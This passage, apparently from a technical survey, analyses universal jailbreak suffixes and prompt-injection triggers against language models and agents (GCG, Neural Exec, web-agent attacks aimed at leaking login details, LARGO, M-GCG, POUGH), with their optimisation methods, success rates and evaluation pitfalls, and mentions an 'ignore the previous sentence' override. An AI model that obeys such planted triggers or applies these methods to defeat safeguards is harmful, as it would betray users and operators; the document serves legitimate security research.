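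The shared search may benefit from better starting points. A separate search always starts from the placeholder, whereas Algorithm 2 starts on each new request with a suffix that already works on the earlier ones. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the starting point matters a great deal on Llama-2. They traced much of the difficulty to the first token of the target, where the model has to begin an answer instead of a refusal. When they optimised for that token alone and then for the full target, held-out success rose from 19.5% to 39.0% with the same total number of steps. But both of their searches used many requests, so this result does not compare shared suffixes with separate ones.

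Chance may also have contributed to the difference, since the 84% describes one suffix from one search, while the 56% is an average over 100 searches, including all the failures. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that suffixes optimised in the same way for single requests differ widely in strength, so another run of the shared search could have produced a much weaker suffix. The shared search also used more computation per suffix, because it tested each candidate on up to 25 requests.

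The two figures may come from different requests, and those in the shared test might have been easier. But easier requests should also have raised AutoPrompt's success rate, which instead fell from 45% to about 35%. This fall also shows that sharing a suffix does not improve every search method.

Later measurements found a much lower success rate on Llama-2. Liu and colleagues reran multi-prompt GCG for 500 steps on requests from HarmBench, a newer benchmark, and used its trained classifier to judge the replies. The suffix for Llama-2 succeeded on 21.7% of the requests used in the search and 19.5% of the held-out ones. On three other chat models, the held-out figures were between 69.4% and 84.4%. The gap between training and held-out requests never exceeded seven percentage points, so the suffixes still worked about as well on new requests as on old ones. The requests, the judge and the run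 all differed from those of 2023, and the results do not show how much each contributed to the lower rate on Llama-2.

### Summing over several models

A suffix fitted to one model may depend on that model's peculiarities. To address this, Zou and colleagues summed losses and gradients over several models, as they did over prompts. With 25 requests and two models, the full sum has 50 terms.

This works directly only if the models share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens and gives each token a number. Entry 500 of the one-hot gradient then refers to the same token in each model, so the entries can be added. A larger model's embeddings may be longer lists of numbers, but its one-hot gradient still has the same number of entries. Gradients with respect to the embeddings themselves could not be added in this way.

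If two models use different tokenizers, entry 500 of the gradient might stand for "tea" in one and a comma in the other, so the summed gradient would be meaningless. When Meade and colleagues tried to combine open models, they could not pair the Gemma or Starling models with Llama-2 because the tokenizers differ.

The restriction applies only to the search. Anyone can paste the finished suffix as text into another model, whose own tokenizer then splits it. The 2023 suffixes transferred to some models that split the text into completely different tokens.

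Zou and colleagues also noticed, without measuring it, that suffixes from searches over several prompts and models more often contained readable fragments. Part of one suffix read like an instruction to repeat the request with an affirmative opening, which is roughly what the loss rewards. Other suffixes had no such structure.

### Transfer in 2023

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on these two plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They used the same 25 requests to optimise all three suffixes, then tested them on 388 others. The table shows success rates, in percent, on commercial models of the time.

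| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

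The method's best-known figures, in the last row, come from trying up to four suffixes on each request, not a single universal suffix. One of the four was made by joining the other three, and Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of them worked. For PaLM-2, they also checked eight replies per attempt and needed only one to comply. The best single suffix worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4. For the combined attack, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures than the table: 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

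Adding Guanaco raised the success rate considerably on Claude 1 and by 13 points on GPT-3.5, but lowered it on GPT-4. With so few suffixes, the effect of the extra models is hard to separate from differences between runs.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the OpenAI models did badly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it partly a copy of the model under attack. Researchers working on images had long known that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. If so, the table reflects how closely each commercial model resembled Vicuna more than how robust it was. A filter in front of Claude may have lowered its figures further by sometimes blocking requests before they reached the model.

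More optimisation did not always help. In the search over four models, the training loss fell steeply in the first half and only slightly in the second, while success on the commercial models rose in the first half and declined in the second. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to the open models. Held-out prompts on those models might not have revealed the overfitting, since a suffix can keep working for new requests on Vicuna while becoming less useful on other models, so detecting it requires a held-out model. The companies had received the results before publication, and Zou and colleagues expected their published examples to stop working.

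### How consistent transfer is

Meade and colleagues tested the claim of reliable transfer on 13 open models. They reused the three combinations of source models from 2023, ran each search three times for up to 24 hours, and used Llama Guard, a trained classifier, to identify harmful replies. They measured the increase in success over the bare request, with negative values set to zero. The word "universal" in their title refers to transfer across models.

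The suffixes transferred to some models but not others. Those from two of the three combinations worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, and those optimised only on Vicuna also worked on Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β the mean increase was zero, so none of the nine suffixes raised the number of harmful replies. Meade and colleagues tested the suffixes on the same requests they had used in the search, so the test did not also require transfer to new requests.

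Optimising on the resistant models did not solve the problem. No suffix found on other models transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Llama-2-13B-Chat, and suffixes did not transfer reliably even between these two. This was partly because the searches often failed on their own source models, and a suffix that fails there provides little evidence about transfer. Two of three suffixes optimised on both Llama-2 models together produced no harmful replies from either. Three suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat alone raised success on that model by an average of four points, and two of the three had no effect.

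Meade and colleagues found that the models that resisted attack had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, while the vulnerable ones had only learned to imitate examples of good replies. To test the difference, they trained a Llama-2 base model to imitate the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy learned to refuse, giving harmful replies only 0.2% of the time on five sets of harmful requests without a suffix. But it did not become robust to GCG, which found effective suffixes for it within the first few steps. Attacks on the original took much longer and often failed.

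Preference training does not always protect a model, though. Starling-7B-α was also preference-trained, and multi-prompt GCG succeeded on 81.2% of held-out requests to it in tests by Liu and colleagues.

Universality across prompts held up much better than transfer. On four vulnerable models, suffixes optimised on 25 requests raised success more on 25 unseen requests from the same benchmark than on the original 25. They also worked on other sets of requests, including hate speech and controversial topics, though less well on one set. The requests were all of similar length, so it is unclear whether the suffixes would work on long ones.

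None of this contradicts the 2023 results. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of them, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, not that such suffixes cannot exist. Zou and colleagues showed that a few selected suffixes can transfer, but repeated searches give a better idea of how often transfer happens.

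### Later models and stricter judges

How researchers judge replies affects all these figures. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks both with the refusal-phrase rule that Zhao and colleagues had also used and by having GPT-4o judge whether each reply was harmful.

| Model | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
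|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% |

The stricter judge lowered the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points on both small models. The phrase rule failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, because its reasoning text rarely contains the listed phrases. Subtracting 30 points from the 88% reported in 2023 gives 58%, still far above the 21.7% that Liu and colleagues measured, so stricter judging alone probably does not explain that difference.

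Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Their evidence is thin because the three models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size. Their search was also small, verifying 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, compared with 256,000 in the original experiments. A larger search might have done better on GPT-OSS-20B. On requests for harmful code, the same search succeeded 12.3% of the time on that model, three times as often as on the standard benchmark. They optimised each suffix for a single request, so their results are relevant to GCG and to judging but don't show how well a shared suffix would do on these models.

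More recent work also finds that transfer depends heavily on the pair of models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more strongly aligned model, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2. Success also varied with the request and the individual suffix.

Hofer and colleagues compared shared and separate strings in tests on software agents. An agent read an email or a document containing a planted instruction with 15 optimised tokens on either side, and an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the instruction, for example by sending a message. They optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B, either for one task or for 18 combinations of tasks together by summing the gradients. They then tested strings that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B against seven other models.

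| Model | Tokens optimised for one task | Tokens optimised for 18 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The shared strings succeeded less often than the single-task strings on the model used in the search, but they kept more of their success rate on other models. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of it, compared with two fifths for the single-task strings. This is consistent with the idea that optimising for several contexts discourages tricks that work in only one, although the advantage almost disappeared on the largest reasoning model. Few attacks succeeded outside the Qwen family. The shared strings occasionally worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash,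 and both kinds failed at least 98% of the time on the three models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

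## Neural Exec: a new sample of contexts at every step

In the 2023 experiments, the attacker was the user, who typed the request and the suffix together. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text in data that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats it as an instruction. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) adapted GCG to this kind of attack. Its search draws a new random sample of contexts at every step, whereas Zou and colleagues had kept a growing list of prompts.

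### Surroundings the attacker cannot see

Suppose a user asks a chat model to summarise a web page about the weather, and the page contains the sentence "Explain in German how rain forms." The model should treat this sentence as part of the text to summarise. If it explains rain in German instead of writing the summary, the prompt injection has worked. This can happen because an application joins its own instructions, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but as Hofer and colleagues point out, nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. The model has to infer from the text which parts are instructions.

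A planted instruction often fails by itself. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, agents running on Qwen3-4B followed plain planted instructions about a quarter of the time in a messaging environment and almost never in one with email and calendars. Attackers therefore add text around the instruction to make the model follow it. When written by hand, this text is usually a command to ignore what came before. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the handwritten text with an optimised trigger.

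The attacker who plants the text doesn't know what the user will ask, what the application's own instructions are, or which other documents the model will read alongside the page. Many applications also cut long documents into pieces and give the model only those that seem relevant to the question, so the attacker can't be sure what text will surround the trigger. Even the trigger's tokens can change, because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on the characters around them. Hofer and colleagues reduced this risk by rejecting any candidate whose tokens changed when they converted it to text and tokenized it again.

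### How the search works

Each context combines a planted instruction $a$ with surroundings $c$, which are the application's prompt and the honest text around the instruction. The trigger $t$ goes on both sides of the instruction, with 15 tokens before it and 5 after it in the main experiments. It has to work for any instruction as well as in any surroundings, so the search looks for

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,a}\big[L(c, t, a)\big]$$

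where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the surroundings and instructions that might occur. Nobody can compute this average exactly, but a random sample of contexts gives an estimate of it.

The target output is the model's own reply to $a$ when $a$ is its only input. In the weather example, this is the explanation of rain that the model would give a user who asked for one. The model can produce these targets for thousands of instructions, so nobody has to write them by hand.

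The loss gives more weight to the beginning of the target. For a target of $n$ tokens, counted from zero, it is

$$L(c, t, a) = -\sum_{m=0}^{n-1} (n-m)^2 \log p(y_m \mid c, t, a, y_0, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

In a ten-token target, the first token has a weight of 100 and the last a weight of 1, and the first three carry 64% of the total. Pasquini and colleagues call this exponential decay, although the formula is quadratic. The weighting compensates for a weakness of the loss, which computes each token's probability as if the model had already produced all the earlier ones correctly. In a real reply, if the opening is wrong, the rest of the target usually never appears. Pasquini and colleagues found that the weighting gave more effective triggers.

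The search repeats these steps:

1. Draw $k$ prompts and $k$ planted instructions at random. Put the current trigger around each instruction, insert the result at a random point in a passage of honest text, and put the passage into the prompt. Compute the gradient of the combined loss over the $k$ contexts.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist tokens and build candidates, much as in GCG.
3. Verify every candidate on the same $k$ contexts, and keep the one with the lowest loss.
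4. Compute the average loss on 100 validation examples, chosen at the start, and stop when it no longer falls consistently.

Early in the search, a candidate can replace several tokens at once, but the maximum gradually falls to one. Larger changes speed up the early steps and let the search find some pairs of tokens that help only in combination, which GCG's single swaps tend to miss.

Scoring every candidate on the same $k$ contexts makes the comparison fair, since no candidate gets an easier sample than another. But the winner's loss on those contexts tends to be lower than its loss on new ones, a bias discussed in a later section.

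The validation examples are necessary because the loss on the current sample does not reliably measure progress. If it rises from 2.1 to 2.4 between two steps, the trigger may have become worse, or the new sample may be harder. The validation examples stay the same, so a change in their average loss reflects a change in the trigger. In most runs, this loss stopped falling after 150 to 250 steps. Algorithm 2 from 2023 does not use validation examples. It uses the prompts it is already optimising for to determine when to add another.

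### Contexts built from pools of parts

Drawing new contexts at every step requires a large supply of them, so Pasquini and colleagues assembled theirs from interchangeable parts. They began with four classes of prompt, which covered tasks on a single text, tasks on code, tasks on several texts, and questions to answer from retrieved passages. Each class had its own pool of tasks. The single-text pool, for example, included summarising, translating into French or German, and rewriting in a formal tone. Another pool held general instructions like those developers put at the start of a prompt.

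Neural Exec took its benign text from existing datasets, using encyclopedia paragraphs from SQuAD 2.0 for the language tasks and snippets from a programming dataset for the code tasks. For prompts with several texts, it used a language model to paraphrase the same paragraph up to five times, imitating sources that cover the same subject. It took the planted instructions from a set of about 50,000 used to train Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and removed those with answers under 150 characters.

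Just 24 items, say 4 tasks, 10 passages, 5 positions and 5 planted instructions, can be combined into 1,000 different contexts. Neural Exec's actual pools gave about a million possible prompts. If $k$ were 10, a 200-step search would draw 2,000 contexts and rarely repeat one.

The variety matters because the search can find tokens that depend on anything that stays the same across prompts. If every training prompt asked for a summary, tokens that work only against summary requests would score as well as tokens that work against any request. If the trigger always came at the end of a passage, the search could find tokens that depend on what usually follows a passage. When a feature varies, tokens that depend on it lose their advantage in the averaged loss.

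However, the million combinations still contain no emails or calendars, and recombining cannot vary a feature that has only one value in the pools.

### New samples compared with fixed and growing sets

Suppose replacing one token would lower the loss by 0.2 on average over all possible contexts, with a standard deviation of 1 between contexts. The average effect over 10 randomly drawn contexts then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so the replacement would appear to raise the loss in about 26% of such samples.

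With 25 contexts, the figure falls to 16%. But if those 25 are a fixed training set, the mistake is permanent, because a replacement that scores badly on them will score just as badly whenever the search tries it again at the same trigger. With new samples, the mistake lasts for one step, because the replacement can then be tested on different contexts. An unrepresentative sample can also lead the search to accept a harmful replacement, but the scores on later samples will probably favour replacing it.

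A fixed set has the advantage that the search tests every candidate on every context, so it immediately detects a swap that spoils the trigger for one of them. The same is true of a growing set for the prompts already in it. With new samples at every step, the trigger itself is the only record of earlier contexts. A swap can undo something that made the trigger work on contexts from fifty steps ago, and the current loss will rise only if the sample happens to include similar ones.

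Ordinary neural network training also uses a new batch of data at each step, but its adjustments are so small that the noise from individual batches averages out. A token swap can't be made that small, so each sample has to represent the pool fairly well by itself. This makes $k$ an important setting, but Pasquini and colleagues do not state its value.

A search on a fixed set of contexts can overfit by using quirks of those contexts to keep lowering its loss. New samples make these quirks useless after one step, but the search can still overfit to whatever the pools have in common.

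Hofer and colleagues optimised shared strings on the same 18 combinations for all 800 steps, and their results illustrate what can happen with a fixed set. Across 80 combinations, including ones not used in the search, these strings succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, about the same as the 23.0% for strings optimised separately for each combination. The success rate was lower on held-out travel-booking tasks than on the combinations used in the search, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting.

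Any extra difficulty in the travel tasks probably does not explain the whole drop, because TAP, a search in which one language model writes and revises the injected text for another, lost little of its success on them.

None of this directly compares new samples with a fixed set, since that would require running the same search both ways. AutoPrompt had already used changing batches before 2024, when *Neural Exec* combined them with GCG's search and with contexts generated from parts.

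*SEAL* (2026), an attack on agents that use tools, brings in the other contexts much later, after optimising a separate trigger for each one. Then, position by position, it picks the token from those triggers that gives the best average score over all contexts. Its analysis favours positions where the gradients from different contexts point in similar directions, because a token chosen to suit one context is then less likely to weaken the attack in the others.

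### Held-out results in 2024

Pasquini and colleagues tested their triggers on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5, which were among the best open models available at the time. They optimised one trigger for each model, starting from random tokens, and tested it on 100 new combinations of prompt and planted instruction. The triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average.

Neural Exec compares its optimised triggers with 12 handwritten ones from earlier papers and blog posts. On every model, the optimised trigger worked at least twice as often as the best handwritten one, with the largest difference on OpenChat 3.5. The paper reports an improvement of 200% to 500%, which seems to mean two to five times the success rate.

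The comparison favours the optimised triggers because each was fitted to one model using its weights, whereas the handwritten triggers were general-purpose text not adapted to the model under test. But it also handicaps them, because the handwritten triggers could use line breaks and the search could not. Line breaks were excluded from the search because applications often split documents at them. Handwritten triggers that someone had spent a day adjusting to each model would be a stronger baseline.

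Mixtral-8x7B, one of the four models under attack, also judged whether each reply carried out the planted instruction. Partial successes counted, so in the weather example a reply that gave both the summary and the explanation of rain would be a success. Pasquini and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions by hand and checked them on only 20 examples.

The test contexts came from the same pools as the training contexts. None of the test combinations had appeared in the search, but some of their parts, such as the request for a formal rewrite, could have. The 91% therefore measures success on new combinations of familiar kinds of material and gives little evidence of how the attack would perform in unfamiliar applications.

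The result does not seem to depend on one lucky run. Two searches for Mistral-7B that differed only in their random seed found triggers that worked about equally well but shared only 5% of their tokens, so there must be many good triggers.

Sampling new contexts did little to help triggers transfer to other models. The trigger for OpenChat 3.5 did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the other three models. This is unsurprising, since the search used the same model at every step. A trigger found by starting the search from a handwritten one was slightly less successful on the model it was optimised for, but transferred much better. The handwritten text presumably kept the search near wording that many models respond to. The trigger for Mistral-7B outperformed the best handwritten one on five fine-tuned versions of that model.

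Research on prompt injection has since moved towards agents and attacks that need no access to the weights, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes in its review of 78 papers published up to October 2025. Hofer and colleagues' results are consistent with this shift. On Qwen3-4B, TAP, which only needs to query the model, succeeded 45.2% of the time with a shared text, nearly twice as often as GCG. Hofer and colleagues' test was stricter than the 2024 test because the agent had to carry out an action correctly, so the drop from 91% to 24.1% does not show that newer models are more robust.

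### Web pages as contexts

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, studied agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent reads a text version of the page and replies with an action, such as a click. Johnson and colleagues started from a GCG program that could handle only one prompt and extended it to $n$ contexts:

$$\min_{t}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y \mid p_i, t, s_i)$$

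This is the general objective for many contexts, with the page, the user's goal and the list of available actions in $p_i$ and $s_i$. The target $y$ has no index because it is the same action in every context. In *Neural Exec*, the trigger has to make the model follow whatever instruction lies inside it, while here the trigger has to produce the one action without a separate instruction. The set of contexts is also fixed here, whereas *Neural Exec* uses a new sample at every step.

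They optimised one trigger for each of five websites, using 25 user goals, and tested it on 200 other goals for the same site. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One target was to make the agent refuse to play on a chess site, which the site's owners might want as a defence against cheating. The lowest success rate across the five sites was 83%.

These tests changed only the user's goal and kept the page the same. To find a trigger that would work on different pages, Johnson and colleagues used copies of login pages and targeted an action that disclosed the user's login details. The trigger succeeded on seven of the eight pages used in the search but only three of eleven new ones, an overfitting gap of about 60 percentage points. On three more of the new pages, the agent disclosed some of the login details.

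The test is so small that each page strongly affects the result, but if the trigger worked equally well on both groups, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Eight pages were probably too few to represent login pages in general. It is unclear whether new samples would have helped, since a search can only draw on the variety in its collection of pages.

On the five websites, the triggers failed most often when the user's goal pointed to one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the model then gives the correct action too high a probability for the trigger to overcome. The triggers also failed when the model began by reasoning about the goal instead of naming an action. They did not transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Mistral-7B. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection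 Attack* (2025), adds that a trigger is useless if the agent's software doesn't accept its target action, so developers can make the attack harder by changing the action format.

### A shared suffix found in continuous space

Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, returned to the problem of refusals and also averaged over several requests, but they did not search over tokens directly. They optimised a suffix $z$ made of freely adjustable vectors, with the loss

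$$L(z) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log p(y_i \mid q_i, z)$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $y_i$ its target opening, and $B = 10$. After ordinary gradient descent on this loss, the model under attack receives the vectors as if they were a message and writes a summary of it, which becomes the text of the suffix. If the text doesn't work well enough, the search turns it back into embeddings and starts another round from there, up to 15 times.

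They drew the ten requests at random, but the training set had only ten, so every round averaged over the same requests. This is therefore a fixed set in the sense used above.

The table gives success rates for shared suffixes on 200 other requests, in percent.

| Model | GCG | LARGO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 9.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 5.5 | 20.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 8.0 | 20.0 |

The suffixes read like ordinary text, unlike those from GCG. Fluent but irrelevant text might confuse a model into complying, so Li, Wang and Mao also had each model turn random vectors into text. The resulting suffixes succeeded on individual requests at most 5.5% of the time, so the optimisation clearly contributed. Suffixes shared across requests succeeded much less often than those optimised separately for each request, which succeeded between 42% and 79% of the time on the three models.

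After each round, the algorithm measured the suffix's success on the 200 requests and used the result to decide whether to stop. If it never stopped early, it returned the suffix with the highest score, so the requests were not a clean held-out set. If 15 suffixes all had a true success rate of 18%, the luckiest would score about 23% on 200 requests, even if their errors were independent. Selection could therefore have added up to about five points, less than LARGO's lead of at least 12 points over GCG.

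The GCG baseline is a bigger concern. GCG scored 9.5% here, but Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for a shared suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Liu and colleagues had reported 19.5% on different requests. Li, Wang and Mao gave both methods the same suffix length, batch size and number of training epochs. But one round of LARGO includes a full run of gradient descent, while one step of GCG changes a single token, so these settings may have put GCG at a disadvantage.

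## POUGH: which prompts to train on and in what order

*Neural Exec* draws its contexts at random from large pools. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained on a fixed set of 50 prompts, chosen for variety and deliberately ordered. They describe this method, called POUGH, in *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*.

### One fixed reply to every prompt

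In goal hijacking, an attacker adds text to a user's prompt so that the model gives a reply the attacker chose instead of answering the user. The universal version uses one fixed suffix for every prompt. If the target is the harmless sentence "Water is good," the suffix has to make the model give exactly that reply whether the user asks about Peru, requests a poem or wants a sum worked out. Every context therefore has the same target, as in Johnson and colleagues' attacks on web agents.

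Searching for a new suffix for each prompt takes far too long to do while the user waits, so Huang and colleagues look for a single suffix in advance. Their ten targets are harmful sentences, such as a false security warning with a link. A system prompt tells the model to be safe and honest, so the suffix has to overcome this instruction as well as the user's question.

They count a success only if the reply matches the target exactly, because changing one word can change what a sentence means. The refusal-phrase rule is much looser, because it counts even a refusal in unusual words as a success. *JailbreakEval* (2024) lists this rule as the second most used way of judging attacks, at 23.1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluators built on the same judge model and finds that their agreement with human labels differs substantially.

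Exact matching never counts a failed reply as a success, whereas checking whether the reply contains the target can, because models often name a planted answer and then reject it, as Ho and colleagues found. However, exact matching counts a reply with the right sentence and one extra word as a failure. Long targets are especially hard to match. If a model got each of 20 tokens right with a probability of 0.99, it would produce the whole sentence about 82% of the time, and with a probability of 0.9 only about 12% of the time.

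Another advantage of the strict test is that the loss and the success rate measure nearly the same thing. If the loss for a prompt is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the complete target has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens must be the most likely one at its position. A model that always picks the most likely token will therefore print the target exactly, if the target includes the token that ends a reply. By contrast, when the goal is to overcome a refusal, a low loss ensures only the opening of the reply.

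A suffix optimised for one prompt almost never passes this test on others. Huang and colleagues optimised 50 suffixes, each for one randomly chosen prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", and tried each suffix on 1,000 test prompts. The average success rate was 0.6%. If each suffix worked on its own prompt, the overfitting gap was more than 99 percentage points.

A handwritten instruction to ignore the previous sentence and output the target did better. It succeeded on 6.3% of test prompts with the false security warning as the target and on 39.9% with "Water is good." The model may have refused more often when the target was a scam message, but the warning is also longer and contains a web address, which makes an exact match harder.

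### M-GCG: every prompt at every step

The main earlier method for this task is M-GCG, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, developed from GCG. It uses every training context at every step and adds momentum, which means that it carries over gradient information from earlier steps:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L_i + \delta\, G_{t-1}$$

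The experiments use $\delta = 1$, which gives every past gradient the same weight as the current one, because $G_{t-1}$ already contains the gradients from earlier steps. A token that has looked promising for many steps can stay on the shortlist even if the latest gradient is less favourable. Momentum affects only the shortlist, because M-GCG still checks each candidate's true loss on all the training contexts.

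With five training examples, M-GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat give the exact target reply in 81% of test cases across seven tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection. GCG without momentum reached 79%. Momentum helped more when the model had to give a fixed message and then address the user's request, raising the success rate from 21% to 37%.

For fixed replies, the rate was lowest on summarisation (36%), a task missing from the training examples. That absence probably doesn't fully explain the low rate, since summarisation had the highest rate of any task (68%) when the model also had to address the request.

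Huang and colleagues found M-GCG slow because they ran it on 50 prompts. They timed a step of their own search on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, at about 4.6 seconds with one active prompt and 191 seconds with 50. Verification took 146 of those 191 seconds. At that rate, 500 steps take about 27 hours, and they stopped M-GCG at that point. They also argue that fitting all the prompts from the start makes it harder for the search to converge.

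The POUGH paper measures compute in prompt-steps, the number of active prompts summed over all steps, because running time depends on the hardware. Ten steps with one prompt and ten with two take 30 prompt-steps, while 500 steps with 50 prompts take 25,000.

### The three parts of POUGH

POUGH first selects varied prompts from a large pool. It measures the similarity of two prompts by the cosine of the angle between the vectors that the model's last layer produces for them. A value near 1 means the prompts are very similar. Finding the least similar 50 of 1,000 prompts by trying every combination would mean checking about $10^{85}$ sets, so POUGH uses a greedy method. It starts with the least similar pair and repeatedly adds the prompt with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen.

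POUGH then sorts the chosen prompts by their similarity to the target reply, with the most similar first. The paper's text clearly recommends this order, but its pseudocode sorts them in reverse.

The table gives made-up similarities for four harmless prompts and the target "Water is good."

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Name a river in France. | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
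| B: Name a river in Spain. | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C: Write a poem about rain. | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D: Add 17 and 25. | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.1 |

Suppose POUGH must choose three of them. It starts with A and D, the least similar pair, at 0.1. B's average similarity to these two is 0.55 and C's is 0.30, so POUGH adds C and leaves out B, which is nearly a copy of A. It then sorts the three by similarity to the target, which gives the order C, A, D. The search therefore begins with the poem about rain, whose subject is closest to the target, and ends with the sum.

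Because POUGH uses average similarity, a near-copy of a chosen prompt can still get into a larger set. Suppose 49 prompts are in the set, and a new one is identical to one of them but has a similarity of only 0.2 to each of the other 48. Its average similarity is about 0.22, so POUGH would prefer it to a prompt with a similarity of 0.25 to all 49. The set that Huang and colleagues used contains both "Generate a unique podcast title." and "Generate a unique username."

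The last part, I-UGH, is a version of GCG that adds prompts to the loss one at a time, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023. They required the suffix to succeed on all active prompts before adding the next, whereas I-UGH requires success on only 80%. With up to four active prompts, a single failure still prevents I-UGH from adding another, because it leaves the success rate at 75% or less. With five or more, I-UGH can add the next prompt even if the suffix fails on up to 20% of the active ones.

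Huang and colleagues chose a threshold below 100% to avoid overfitting, but their results show no sign that a higher one causes it. For a threatening message of 20 tokens, the target in most of their smaller experiments, success on test prompts was 24.7% with a threshold of 10%, 46.3% with 50%, 92.6% with 80% and 93.0% with 90%. The threshold also determines when the search ends, so the searches with low thresholds probably did badly because they stopped too soon. The 80% threshold did save time, since the search with 90% took about one and a half times as long.

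### Comparison with M-GCG

The main comparison used Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 50 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The table gives averages over the ten target sentences.

| Method | Test success | Lowest and highest target | Cost in prompt-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on one prompt | 0.84% | 0.0% to 7.1% | 462 |
| M-GCG, stopped after 500 steps | 54.26% | 0.0% to 94.3% | 25,000 |
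| I-UGH | 85.50% | 70.8% to 92.5% | 7,613 |
| POUGH | 93.41% | 82.9% to 98.7% | 5,626 |

By the timings above, POUGH's average number of prompt-steps takes about six hours. It needed fewer prompt-steps than I-UGH for seven of the ten targets. For one of the other three, it needed 23,478, about five times as many as I-UGH.

M-GCG's 54.26% comes from a run that was stopped partway. An earlier version of the study, *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs* (2024), also reports results for up to 1,000 steps, by which point M-GCG's average had risen to 83.84%. On two targets where it still scored 0% after 500 steps, it reached 89.7% and 93.5%. The 2025 paper omits these results.

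With the longer run, M-GCG does better than POUGH on seven of the ten targets. Its average is lower mainly because it reached only 4.3% on one target and 65.1% on another. POUGH's stopping rule may partly explain M-GCG's lead on the seven targets, since POUGH stops searching once the suffix works on 80% of the training prompts, while M-GCG can keep improving. POUGH's clearest advantage is therefore that it used about 12% as much compute as the longer M-GCG runs. It was also more consistent across targets.

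Even the difference in compute depends on how many prompts M-GCG uses. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on five examples, or 5,000 prompt-steps, slightly less than POUGH's average. But they tested it on a narrower range of requests than Alpaca's, so five examples might not be enough for Alpaca.

POUGH also worked on three other open models, with average success rates of 85.06% on Vicuna-7B, 81.29% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 80.91% on Guanaco-7B. Mistral took more than twice as many prompt-steps as either of the others. On Quora questions instead of Alpaca instructions, the average success rate on Llama-2 was 89.24%. A longer threatening message of 50 tokens lowered success from 92.6% to 80.2% and increased the computation about sevenfold.

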